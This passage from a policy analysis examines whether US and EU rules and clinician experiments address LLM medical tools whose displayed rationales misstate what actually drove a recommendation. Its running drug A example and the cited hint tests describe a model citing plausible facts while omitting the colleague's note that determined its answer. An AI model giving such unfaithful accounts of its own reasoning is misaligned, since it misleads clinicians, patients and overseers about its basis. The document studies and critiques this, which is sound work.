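Whether the stated reasons match what drove the output is not among them. The closest is communication, which includes automation bias.

The FDA based this approach on how doctors are assessed, with standardised tests followed by observation in more realistic settings. Medical exams mostly reward correct answers and convincing reasoning. An LLM can produce both while leaving out what determined its answer, as the hint tests showed. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA is considering whether users have enough clinical knowledge to evaluate an output independently, which the agency links to Criterion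 4. This again relies on clinicians to catch such omissions.

According to Innolitics, the FDA has proposed that developers test the final product as they will deploy it, instead of the underlying LLM alone. This would help in assessing faithfulness because a model's score can change with the prompt. Under the proposal for updates, a developer that modifies a device could repeat the original tests to see whether performance has changed. However, those tests would probably miss an update that left the LLM's answers equally accurate but made its rationales less faithful.

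The FDA also suggests having independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs after a product goes on sale. These reviewers might notice a rationale that contradicts the record. But the drug A rationale is consistent with the record, so they would have no reason to flag it.

### Source attributes in health-record software

Separate US rules cover electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for record systems. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals and many clinicians need certified systems to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments. ONC finalised its HTI-1 rule in December 2023, and developers of certified products with decision support had to meet its requirements for predictive tools by the start of 2025.

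HTI-1 covers tools that learn relationships from training data and produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. This definition is broad enough to include an LLM, and the rule applies whether or not the FDA considers the tool a device. If the developer supplies such a tool as part of its certified product, users must be able to see 31 pieces of plain-language information, called source attributes, in nine groups.

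| Group | Examples of what the developer discloses |
|---|---|
| Details and output | Who developed and funded the tool, and what kind of output it gives |
| Purpose | Intended use, patients, users and role in decisions |
| Cautions | Uses to avoid, known risks and limitations |
| Development and inputs | How the developer selected training data, and whether inputs include age, sex or race |
| Fairness in development | Steps taken to reduce bias |
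| External validation | Who tested the tool, where and on which patients |
| Performance measures | Validity and fairness in test data and in outside data |
| Ongoing maintenance | How the developer monitors validity and fairness |
| Updates | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects problems |

These facts can help a hospital decide whether to buy or switch on a tool. For instance, a hospital that treats mostly elderly patients could see that the developer had validated a model only on younger patients.

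But none of the attributes describes an individual output. Suppose the tool recommends drug A for one patient and drug B for another. Both recommendations come with the same 31 attributes, so the attributes cannot explain the difference. The input disclosures show whether the model uses particular characteristics, such as age, but not how much age mattered for one patient. Free-text notes are not on that list of characteristics, so this part of the rule would not reveal that the tool reads them.

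The HTI-1 requirements most relevant to explanations are those for managing risk. Developers must analyse risks to eight characteristics of a predictive tool, including validity, safety and "intelligibility". A developer could reasonably treat an unfaithful rationale as a risk to intelligibility, since users would misunderstand how the tool reached its result. The rule does not require that interpretation or any particular test.

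The rule also leaves a gap for tools from other companies. If a hospital adds a tool that the record developer does not supply, the record system must be able to hold the tool's source attributes, but the developer does not have to fill them in.

### The proposal to remove these duties

In December 2025 ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove more than half of its certification criteria and end its requirements for predictive tools, which it calls the AI "model card" requirements. Comments closed on 27 February 2026. The HTI-1 duties end only if a final rule removing them takes effect, so developers and hospitals need to check the current certification criteria to know which requirements apply.

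HTI-1 never included a check on faithfulness, so removing the source attributes would not weaken one. It would take away basic information about the model, especially for exempt software, for which the FDA only recommends such disclosures.

| Instrument | Binding? | About the model | About the individual output | About faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA labelling and quality regulations | Yes, for devices | Directions for safe use and validation against user needs | No specific duty to explain it | No express duty |
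| FDA draft guidance, 2025 | No | Inputs, data, accuracy, subgroups and limitations | What it means, how to use it and what any visualisation shows | "Appropriate testing" of explanations, with no test named |
| Three-regulator transparency principles, 2024 | No | Intended use, development, performance and limits | Its logic, when available | Implied by the definition of logic, with no test |
| Forum's machine learning principles, 2025 | No | Sound engineering, representative data and monitoring | Clear information for users | No test |
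| FDA discussion paper on generative AI, 2026 | No | Ten proposed areas of testing | Communication, uncertainty and consistency | Not among the ten areas |
| HTI-1 | Yes, for certified health-record products, unless a final rule removes the duties | 31 source attributes and risk management | No reason for a particular patient's result | No express duty, though "intelligibility" could cover it |
| HTI-5 proposal | No, unless finalised | Would remove the HTI-1 duties for predictive tools | Would add nothing | Would add nothing |

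## What does European law require of an explanation?

European law imposes more binding duties on explanations than US law does, but none of its duties on medical AI expressly requires a displayed reason to be the real reason for the output. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make outputs interpretable and to supply correct instructions. Those duties will apply to AI medical devices from 2 August 2028. The clearest requirement for a truthful explanation comes from a 2025 data protection ruling about a credit score, but it probably does not cover most recommendations that a clinician reviews.

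### From medical device to high-risk AI system

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. The Regulation has no equivalent of the US exemption for tools that let a professional review the basis for a recommendation, so a developer cannot avoid European device rules by displaying a rationale.

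Rule 11 of the Regulation puts software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions in risk class IIa by default. The software belongs in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. The drug A tool would probably be above class IIa, since the wrong antibiotic can kill a patient with pneumonia.

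Devices in all three classes need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that an AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the laws in Annex I, and the product needs a third-party assessment such as this. Annex I includes the Medical Device Regulation, so most AI medical devices are high-risk. Some class I devices may not be high-risk because manufacturers can certify them themselves, but Rule 11 leaves little decision support in class I.

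Suppose a tool calculates a drug dose with a fixed formula and uses an LLM only to write the rationale. The developer could argue that the LLM is not a safety component, because a 2026 amending law, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance. But the law still treats any AI as a safety component if its failure would endanger health, and a false rationale that persuaded a doctor to give the wrong dose would arguably do that.

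The Medical Device Coordination Group, or MDCG (2025), and the EU's AI Board issued guidance, MDCG 2025-6, on how the two laws fit together. It is not legally binding. According to OpenRegulatory's summary, *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), high-risk status under the AI Act does not change a device's class. Manufacturers can use one quality system and one set of technical documents for both laws, as long as these cover everything each law requires.

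The guidance also distinguishes the AI Act's "deployer", the organisation that uses the system under its authority (usually the hospital), from device law's "user", the person operating the device (usually the clinician). The Act's main transparency duty is owed to the deployer. A hospital's IT department could understand the drug A tool well in general while a doctor on the ward misunderstood one recommendation. According to GMP Publishing's *EU Dual Application of MDR/IVDR and AI Act for AI-based Medical Devices*, the guidance also covers explainability and human oversight. However, it is not binding, so it cannot add a faithfulness duty that neither law contains.

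### Article 13: outputs that a hospital can interpret

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, but it does not define "interpret". On a narrow reading, a hospital can interpret a 30% risk score if it knows which event the score predicts and over what period, even if it does not know why a particular patient scored 30%. The drug A rationale would then not breach the article, because deployers understand what a recommendation to give drug A means.

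On a broader reading, a clinician misinterprets the recommendation if they think it came from the patient's history when it came from a colleague's note. The words "use it appropriately" give this reading some support, because a clinician whom the rationale leads to treat a copy of the colleague's choice as an independent second opinion is not using the recommendation appropriately.

The developer must also supply instructions containing "concise, complete, correct and clear information". This is the only part of Article 13 that requires anything to be correct, and it applies to the instructions, not to text that the software generates for one patient. Whether an unfaithful rationale causes a breach therefore depends on how the developer describes it in the instructions. If the developer describes the rationale as a list of the facts that determined the recommendation, the drug A test shows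 that the instructions are incorrect. Describing it as a list of facts that support the recommendation would be correct, although someone could still argue that the instructions are incomplete.

One item in the instructions directly concerns explanations. The developer must describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output". A developer whose system lacks this ability seems to have nothing to describe, so the item does not oblige anyone to build an explanation. Similarly, the US, Canadian and British regulators' principle is that developers should communicate a device's logic when that logic is available.

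The instructions must include any "known or foreseeable circumstance" that may lead to risks to health and safety when people use the system as intended. This may be the most useful requirement for faithfulness, although it doesn't mention explanations. It goes further than the FDA's request for known limitations because it also covers foreseeable circumstances, and published hint tests have already made it foreseeable that an LLM's rationale will omit something decisive. However, the developer might meet the duty with one line warning that the rationale may leave out information that influenced the recommendation, which would be true but wouldn't help the doctor find the note.

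### Article 14: people who can oversee the system

Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge of oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available
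- disregard or override the output
- stop the system

The duty on correct interpretation is probably the best basis in the Act for objecting to an unfaithful rationale. A rationale is an interpretation tool, and a doctor who uses the drug A rationale as intended will reach a false conclusion about where the recommendation came from. Nothing on the screen gives the doctor a reason to search the notes for a colleague's earlier choice, so in this case the developer would have a weak defence in saying that the doctor could interpret the recommendation from the whole record without the rationale.

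The duty on automation bias is easier to meet. It requires developers to enable people to stay aware of the bias. A training session or an on-screen warning might be enough, even if doctors still followed wrong advice just as often. Awareness also would not have protected the careful clinician in the missed-allergy example.

Being free to override the tool is also of limited use to a doctor who has no sign that anything is wrong.

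Article 14 aims to reduce risks that remain after a developer has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those requirements as the duties in Articles 9 to 13 and 15, which include risk management, record keeping and transparency.

If nobody checks under Article 13 whether the rationale is true, the arrangement is somewhat circular, because Article 14 leaves the clinician to catch the resulting errors, and the clinician's main tool for that is the same rationale.

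### Articles 15 and 26: accuracy, and the hospital's own duties

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and their instructions must state the accuracy the developer measured. Regulators will most likely apply the accuracy requirement to recommendations, so the drug A tool could comply as long as its choices were usually right. The requirement arguably covers rationales too, because the Act's definition of an AI system counts generated content as an output. But the drug A rationale is accurate about the patient and inaccurate about the software, and Article 15 does not specify which kind of accuracy matters.

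The Act's preamble urges developers to communicate performance figures without "misleading statements" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 74*). A developer would have to present a faithfulness score fairly only if it had measured and published one.

Article 15 could still lead to a test of faithfulness. The Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy, robustness and other relevant performance metrics. Faithfulness could become one of those metrics once researchers can measure it more reliably.

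Hospitals have separate duties to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and monitor how the system works. A hospital would not breach these duties just because its software displayed an unfaithful rationale, since the hospital did not write the rationale and cannot easily test it.

The hospital's duties change once it learns of the problem. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer with reason to think that a system may present a risk, even when used as instructed, must tell the developer or distributor and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. Testing the drug A tool on edited records might well give a hospital such a reason, but a hospital that had never tested the tool could keep using it. This gives hospitals an incentive not to test, and the US rules give developers a similar one.

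Article 26 also requires hospitals to keep any of the system's automatic logs they control for at least six months. If a log identified the model version and contained the record the tool read, an investigator could rerun the case without the colleague's note. The Act does not explicitly require logs to contain that much.

### Article 86: a right that misses most medical devices

Article 86 gives patients a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the patient considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The patient can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

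However, the European Commission's *Article 86* limits the right to systems in Annex III, a list of high-risk uses such as credit scoring. Most AI medical devices are instead classed as high-risk under Annex I. The Article 26 duty to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system has the same limit.

Annex III overlaps with medicine mainly in its entry on emergency triage. Osborne Clarke reports that the Commission's draft guidelines include software that prioritises patients in an emergency department, even if it does not formally assess them. The draft excludes tools that manage appointments or transcribe emergency calls.

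The European Commission treats AI that a public authority uses to evaluate who is eligible for a mammogram invitation as an Annex III system. Oddly, a woman who lost her invitation because of such a system could ask for an explanation under Article 86, but a woman whose mammogram was misread by an AI device could not, unless the device also had an Annex III use.

An unfaithful rationale might not breach Article 86 even where the article applies. Suppose triage software gives a patient low priority because of a remark in an old note, but its rationale cites normal blood pressure. A nurse checks the blood pressure and agrees with the low priority. If the patient asks for an explanation and the hospital repeats the rationale, it accurately describes the nurse's reasons. The rationale misstates why the software suggested low priority, but the system's "role" may mean only that the software suggested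 a priority and the nurse confirmed it.

The European consumer organisation BEUC argues for a more demanding reading in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), which says that Article 86 must enable people to challenge AI decisions effectively. On that view, the hospital's answer would fail, because it would lead the patient to dispute the blood pressure reading rather than the old note that needed correcting.

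### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains an older right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). The facts of that case are close to the problem of unfaithful rationales.

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had rated her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear indications that this information was incorrect, since the actual profiling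 had led to the refusal.

The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" in using her data to obtain the result. If the actual result differed from the one the company had reported to her, the company had to explain how it obtained the actual one. The system's complexity did not excuse the company from explaining it.

The court also said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But it could be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This is close to describing the result of an ablation test. For drug A, the explanation would be: "Without the note saying that you had started on drug A, the software would have recommended a different drug. Your hospital stay and earlier antibiotics made no difference."

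An ordinary LLM rationale that omitted the note would not meet this standard, even if it were plausible. To give a better answer, the hospital would probably need the developer to run the tool on edited copies of the patient's record.

The ruling is less clear about how anyone would check the explanation. An expert in the Austrian case wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the customer's data, the formula and the value it had assigned to each factor. The expert also wanted it to disclose scores from the six months before and after the customer's, so that the customer could verify the information. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list of disclosures. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person can see. A court could therefore examine the system more closely than the person affected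 could.

### When a clinician makes the final decision

The ruling concerned decisions under Article 22(1) of the GDPR, which covers those "based solely on automated processing". A doctor who reads the record, considers the drug A recommendation and prescribes the drug has made the decision, so it is not solely automated. The patient therefore has no clear right to the explanation the CJEU described. The GDPR's access provision requires this information "at least" in solely automated cases, which leaves room to argue that other cases qualify too, but the ruling did not extend the right to them.

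An earlier CJEU judgment makes the boundary less certain. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to enter a contract. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes the Dun & Bradstreet ruling as building on that case. A patient could argue by analogy that if a hospital's doctors accept nearly all of the tool's recommendations, the tool is in effect making the decisions.

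The argument is plausible but far from certain to succeed. Neither case involved medical software, and a doctor has a professional duty to judge each patient independently. A high acceptance rate could also mean the recommendations are good. Records showing that doctors approved recommendations within seconds, without opening the patient's notes, would be much stronger evidence.

A displayed rationale makes this argument harder for the patient to make. A doctor who checks the hospital stay and the earlier antibiotics has visibly reviewed the recommendation, and the hospital can cite this as proof of human involvement. The rationale for drug A could therefore help keep the decision outside the one European rule that would have required a true account of it.

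Hospitals have another reason to keep a clinician involved. The GDPR bars solely automated decisions based on health data unless the patient gives explicit consent or a law allows the processing on grounds of substantial public interest.

Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 is not limited to solely automated decisions. The two rights have different gaps, but neither covers the most common kind of clinical decision support.

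| | Annex III system, such as emergency triage | Other AI medical device |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides alone | GDPR right | GDPR right |
| Clinician decides using the software's output | Article 86 | Neither right |

### The missing standards

Most developers will follow a harmonised standard rather than interpret "sufficiently transparent" themselves. European standards bodies write these technical documents at the Commission's request. A developer that follows one is legally presumed to have met the duties the standard covers. Notified bodies are also likely to use standards when they assess devices.

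These standards are late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Taylor Wessing wrote in May 2026 that the necessary standards were not yet in place. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to request standards that would help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and product laws together.

The content of a transparency standard could matter more for faithfulness than the wording of Article 13. A standard that required developers to test whether cited facts affect the output would make it difficult to sell a system that gives rationales like drug A's. If the standard only required a description of what the rationale contains, a developer could claim conformity without running that test.

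### The delay to 2028

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, Parliament passed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 16 June 2026, the Council adopted it on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July.

| Duties | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
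| Article 86 right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the right to an explanation, but under the Omnibus, the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. It is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then. A triage tool that is also a medical device falls under both the December 2027 date and the Omnibus's later date for medical devices, and the earlier one seems to apply.

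Many existing products may avoid the new duties for longer. The Act will apply to a system marketed before its start date only if the developer significantly changes the design after that date. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A private hospital could therefore keep using an unchanged 2027 device even if nobody had assessed its rationales under Articles 13 and 14.

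The delay was a compromise, since manufacturers had wanted medical devices removed almost entirely from the Act's high-risk regime. Parliament proposed moving the Medical Device Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Devices would still have been classed as high-risk, but Articles 13, 14, 15 and 26 would no longer have applied to them directly. The final law moved only machinery to Section B. MedTech Europe's *Reaction to the provisional agreement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that devices remain subject to both the Act and device law. The trade association said it would continue its campaign during the revision of device law.

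The Commission can still narrow the duties. By 2 August 2027 it must adopt legal acts specifying where device law already gives equal or better protection, so that particular requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 can be limited. Parliament or the Council can block these acts. Device law already regulates instructions for use, and Article 7 of the Medical Device Regulation bans misleading claims, so the Commission might treat parts of the AI Act's Article 13 as duplication. The Medical Device Regulation has no specific equivalent to the requirements on helping clinicians interpret AI outputs and stay aware of automation bias, so those would be harder to treat as duplication.

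A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would go further, making device law the main framework for medical AI and applying the AI Act only to a limited extent, according to Taylor Wessing. In June 2026, MedTech Europe described the revision as ongoing. If the proposal becomes law before August 2028, device manufacturers may never have to comply with Articles 13 and 14 in their present form.

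## Do displayed rationales make clinicians trust wrong advice?

US and European rules both rely on clinicians to catch a tool's mistakes, partly by reading the reasons it displays. In experiments, however, clinicians often follow wrong advice. Adding an explanation does not generally make this worse and sometimes helps, but it is an unreliable safeguard. Researchers know much less about whether an explanation's faithfulness matters, because none of the clinician experiments described below compared a faithful rationale with an unfaithful one.

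### How far wrong advice misleads clinicians

A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written patient cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. The researchers offered half of the physicians error-free recommendations. For the other half, they put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

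Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (interval 8.3 to 19.7).

The loss from reading a wrong recommendation was probably larger. The average covers all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the rest lost nothing, those who consulted it lost about 40 points on the flawed cases.

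Both groups had access to the LLM, so these figures compare wrong advice with correct advice, and some of the loss is the help that correct advice would have given. The trial also can't show whether the LLM's reasons made its errors more convincing, because the two groups differed only in whether the recommendations contained errors.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows how much a radiologist's experience matters. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

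| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. These experiments support the FDA's concern about automation bias much better than the 2004 paper the agency cites.

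### What an explanation on the image adds

In 2022 and 2023, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states took part in a randomised experiment on whether heat maps protect against a biased AI model. They read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each vignette included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Each clinician judged two cases unaided and six with a model's prediction, and three of those predictions were systematically biased. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps with the predictions.

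Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far their accuracy moved from that baseline, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about 2.3 points of the loss from the biased model, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have done nothing or offset more than half of the harm. The result is more informative about the opposite worry, that a heat map makes a wrong prediction more persuasive. If that happened here, it probably added less than 3 points of harm.

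The same figures suggest roughly how often a tool can be biased before it does more harm than good. If a share p of its predictions are biased, the average change in accuracy without heat maps is 2.9(1 − p) − 11.3p, which is positive when p is below about 20%. With heat maps, the limit is about 33%. The gap between those limits is uncertain because it depends on small differences, but in both cases one badly biased prediction can cancel the benefit of several good ones.

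*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reported a better result for explanations. Radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays with help from an AI. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of diseased and healthy images classified correctly, was 79.1% without explanations and 83.8% with them, a difference of 4.7 points (interval 1.1 to 8.3). Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased images, so the gain must have come from the healthy ones. These figures imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 68% of healthy images without explanations and 77% with them.

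The results may differ because the tasks differ. If an explanation marks a supposed lesion, a radiologist can look at that spot and decide whether anything is there. It is harder to tell from a highlighted area of lung whether pneumonia or heart failure is making the patient breathless.

Another experiment, published in 2024, compared two kinds of explanation. 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with advice from a fictional AI tool. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw boxes drawn around the areas that supposedly informed the diagnosis. Others saw a typical image of the suggested disease to compare with the patient's.

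| Advice | Physicians correct with boxes | Physicians correct with a typical image |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes helped when the advice was right but made no significant difference when it was wrong, though with only two wrong cases per physician the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Physicians also agreed faster with both right and wrong advice when they saw boxes. The researchers call this "reliance without verification" and warn that it could increase over-reliance. The boxes may also have made checking quicker, but that explanation is less convincing for the wrong advice, where the faster physicians were no more accurate.

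This experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether either display was better than none. The physicians also did not record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so some of those who agreed with wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it.

Results across the wider literature are just as mixed. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which prominently featured explanations or displays of uncertainty. These improved interpretability and diagnostic accuracy in 38 studies. In 22, the effects depended on the format, and some formats increased mental effort or over-reliance. The two groups overlap, and counting studies gives small experiments as much weight as large ones.

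### What a written rationale adds

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of written rationales in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and one or two scans, and asked them to write a diagnosis in their own words. One group worked without AI. The other three each saw GPT-4's answer in a different form: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis.

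| Display | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | Radiologists who gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The 12.2-point gain with a chain of thought is measured against no AI, so it includes the benefit of the diagnosis itself. The gain over the group that saw little or no explanation better measures what the rationale added. It was 7.2 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 14.2.

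Part of those 7.2 points could come from GPT-4 being more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning. It got 16 of the 20 cases right with a chain of thought and 15 without. That extra case could add up to 5 points if the advice led every radiologist who would have missed it to get it right.

Spitzer and colleagues checked this using only cases where GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were all correct or all incorrect across the three displays. On those cases, the radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with a chain of thought, 95.8% with a list and 89.6% with little or no explanation. The chain of thought had no significant effect. They note that this check excludes the cases where AI support made the most difference. In a separate analysis that used all the cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, the chain of thought still did better. Its advantage is therefore possible but uncertain.

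The researchers think chain-of-thought explanations had the advantage because step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists spot the LLM's errors. The results for wrong diagnoses only partly support this. Radiologists who read a chain of thought gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis 30% of the time, which was less often than those who saw the list but about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. Compared with that last group, they were somewhat more likely to agree with GPT-4 when it was right.

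The rationales could have raised accuracy in this experiment simply by persuading radiologists to agree with GPT-4 more often. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so more agreement would have improved their average even if they had checked its answers less carefully. A display with the same effect could do harm if the tool were less accurate.

When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists in the chain-of-thought group agreed with it surprisingly often even if the explanation was medically wrong (94%, compared with 91% when the explanation was correct). In the other two groups, a wrong explanation lowered agreement by 9 to 13 points. The chain-of-thought result could be reassuring, since radiologists who recognise the right diagnosis should accept it whatever reasons come with it. But it also suggests that a bad reason may not work well as a warning.

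In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of a model's diagnoses before adding its reasoning. At a Chinese hospital, 28 physicians each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases. They answered first unaided, then after seeing the ten diagnoses ChatGPT-o1 considered most likely, and again after reading its reasoning. The list of diagnoses significantly improved their scores, mainly among doctors who were not blood specialists. Reading the reasoning did not significantly improve scores further. However, the study could have missed a small benefit with so few physicians, and they had already committed to two answers before they read the reasoning.

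Yu and colleagues also report that the reasoning did not undo the harm from lists that missed the correct diagnosis. The odds of a physician failing to improve were 46 times higher with such a list and 54 times higher after the physician read the reasoning, but the interval for the second estimate runs from about 7 to almost 7,000. The comparison is also nearly circular, because an answer counted as improved only if it contained the correct diagnosis, which these lists could hardly supply. The result does not show that reading the reasoning made physicians more attached to a wrong answer.

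### Does it matter whether the rationale is faithful?

The experiments so far varied whether an explanation was present, what form it took, or whether it was medically correct, none of which is the same as faithfulness. The drug A rationale would count as correct in the radiology experiment because both facts it cites are true and relevant.

In the experiment with 220 physicians, the explanations could not have been faithful, because no model had produced the advice and three radiologists created the boxes and chose the typical images. The physicians' behaviour still changed with the kind of explanation they saw. An explanation can therefore influence clinicians without describing any real computation, but the experiment does not show whether a faithful one would have influenced them differently.

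Afolabi and colleagues had three LLMs, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, each answer 30 questions that members of the public had posted on a medical forum. Five physicians rated the answers for logical consistency, accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm. Ten lay people rated how easy the answers were to understand and act on, and how much they trusted them.

The physicians gave ChatGPT the best scores of the three models for accuracy, completeness and urgency, and judged its answers the least likely to cause harm. The lay raters liked all three models about equally. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete were harder for lay people to understand.

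The paper presents the physicians' ratings as assessments of faithfulness, but such ratings measure plausibility. The physicians preferred ChatGPT, although Claude was more open about its influences, mentioning wrong hints far more often in the paper's hint tests. Those tests used exam questions instead of patients' questions, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but they give no reason to think that expert approval indicates faithfulness.

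*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) comes closer to the question, although it tested high school graduates, not clinicians. Participants saw eight difficult science and mathematics problems with an LLM's answers, half of which were wrong. They knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. They had to judge whether each answer was correct, and they earned a bonus for judging well.

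The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw either the LLM's full chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. The false-trust rate is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| Display | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference, in points | False-trust rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
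| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues' results don't fit well with their conclusion that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. The group that saw only the answer had the highest false-trust rate, and every kind of explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The full chain of thought made people much more willing to accept right answers but no more willing to accept wrong ones. The researchers suggest that the answer-only group did badly because its members lacked the knowledge to judge a bare answer. That is plausible, but it also means that the explanations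 gave the other groups something useful.

Only the argument for the answer increased acceptance of wrong answers, and by less than 4 points. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The experiment also allows a rough comparison between two kinds of explanation, only one of which could have reflected how the LLM reached its answers. DeepSeek R1, the model that answered the questions, generated the chain of thought before its answers, so the chain of thought could have been faithful, though it may not have been. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided arguments afterwards, so they could not have been a record of R1's reasoning. Yet participants said the arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the chain of thought.

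This matches an earlier finding by Sharma and colleagues, which Palod and colleagues cite. People who saw LLM answers one at a time, as clinicians normally do, rated them equally trustworthy whether their explanations were genuine or unfaithful.

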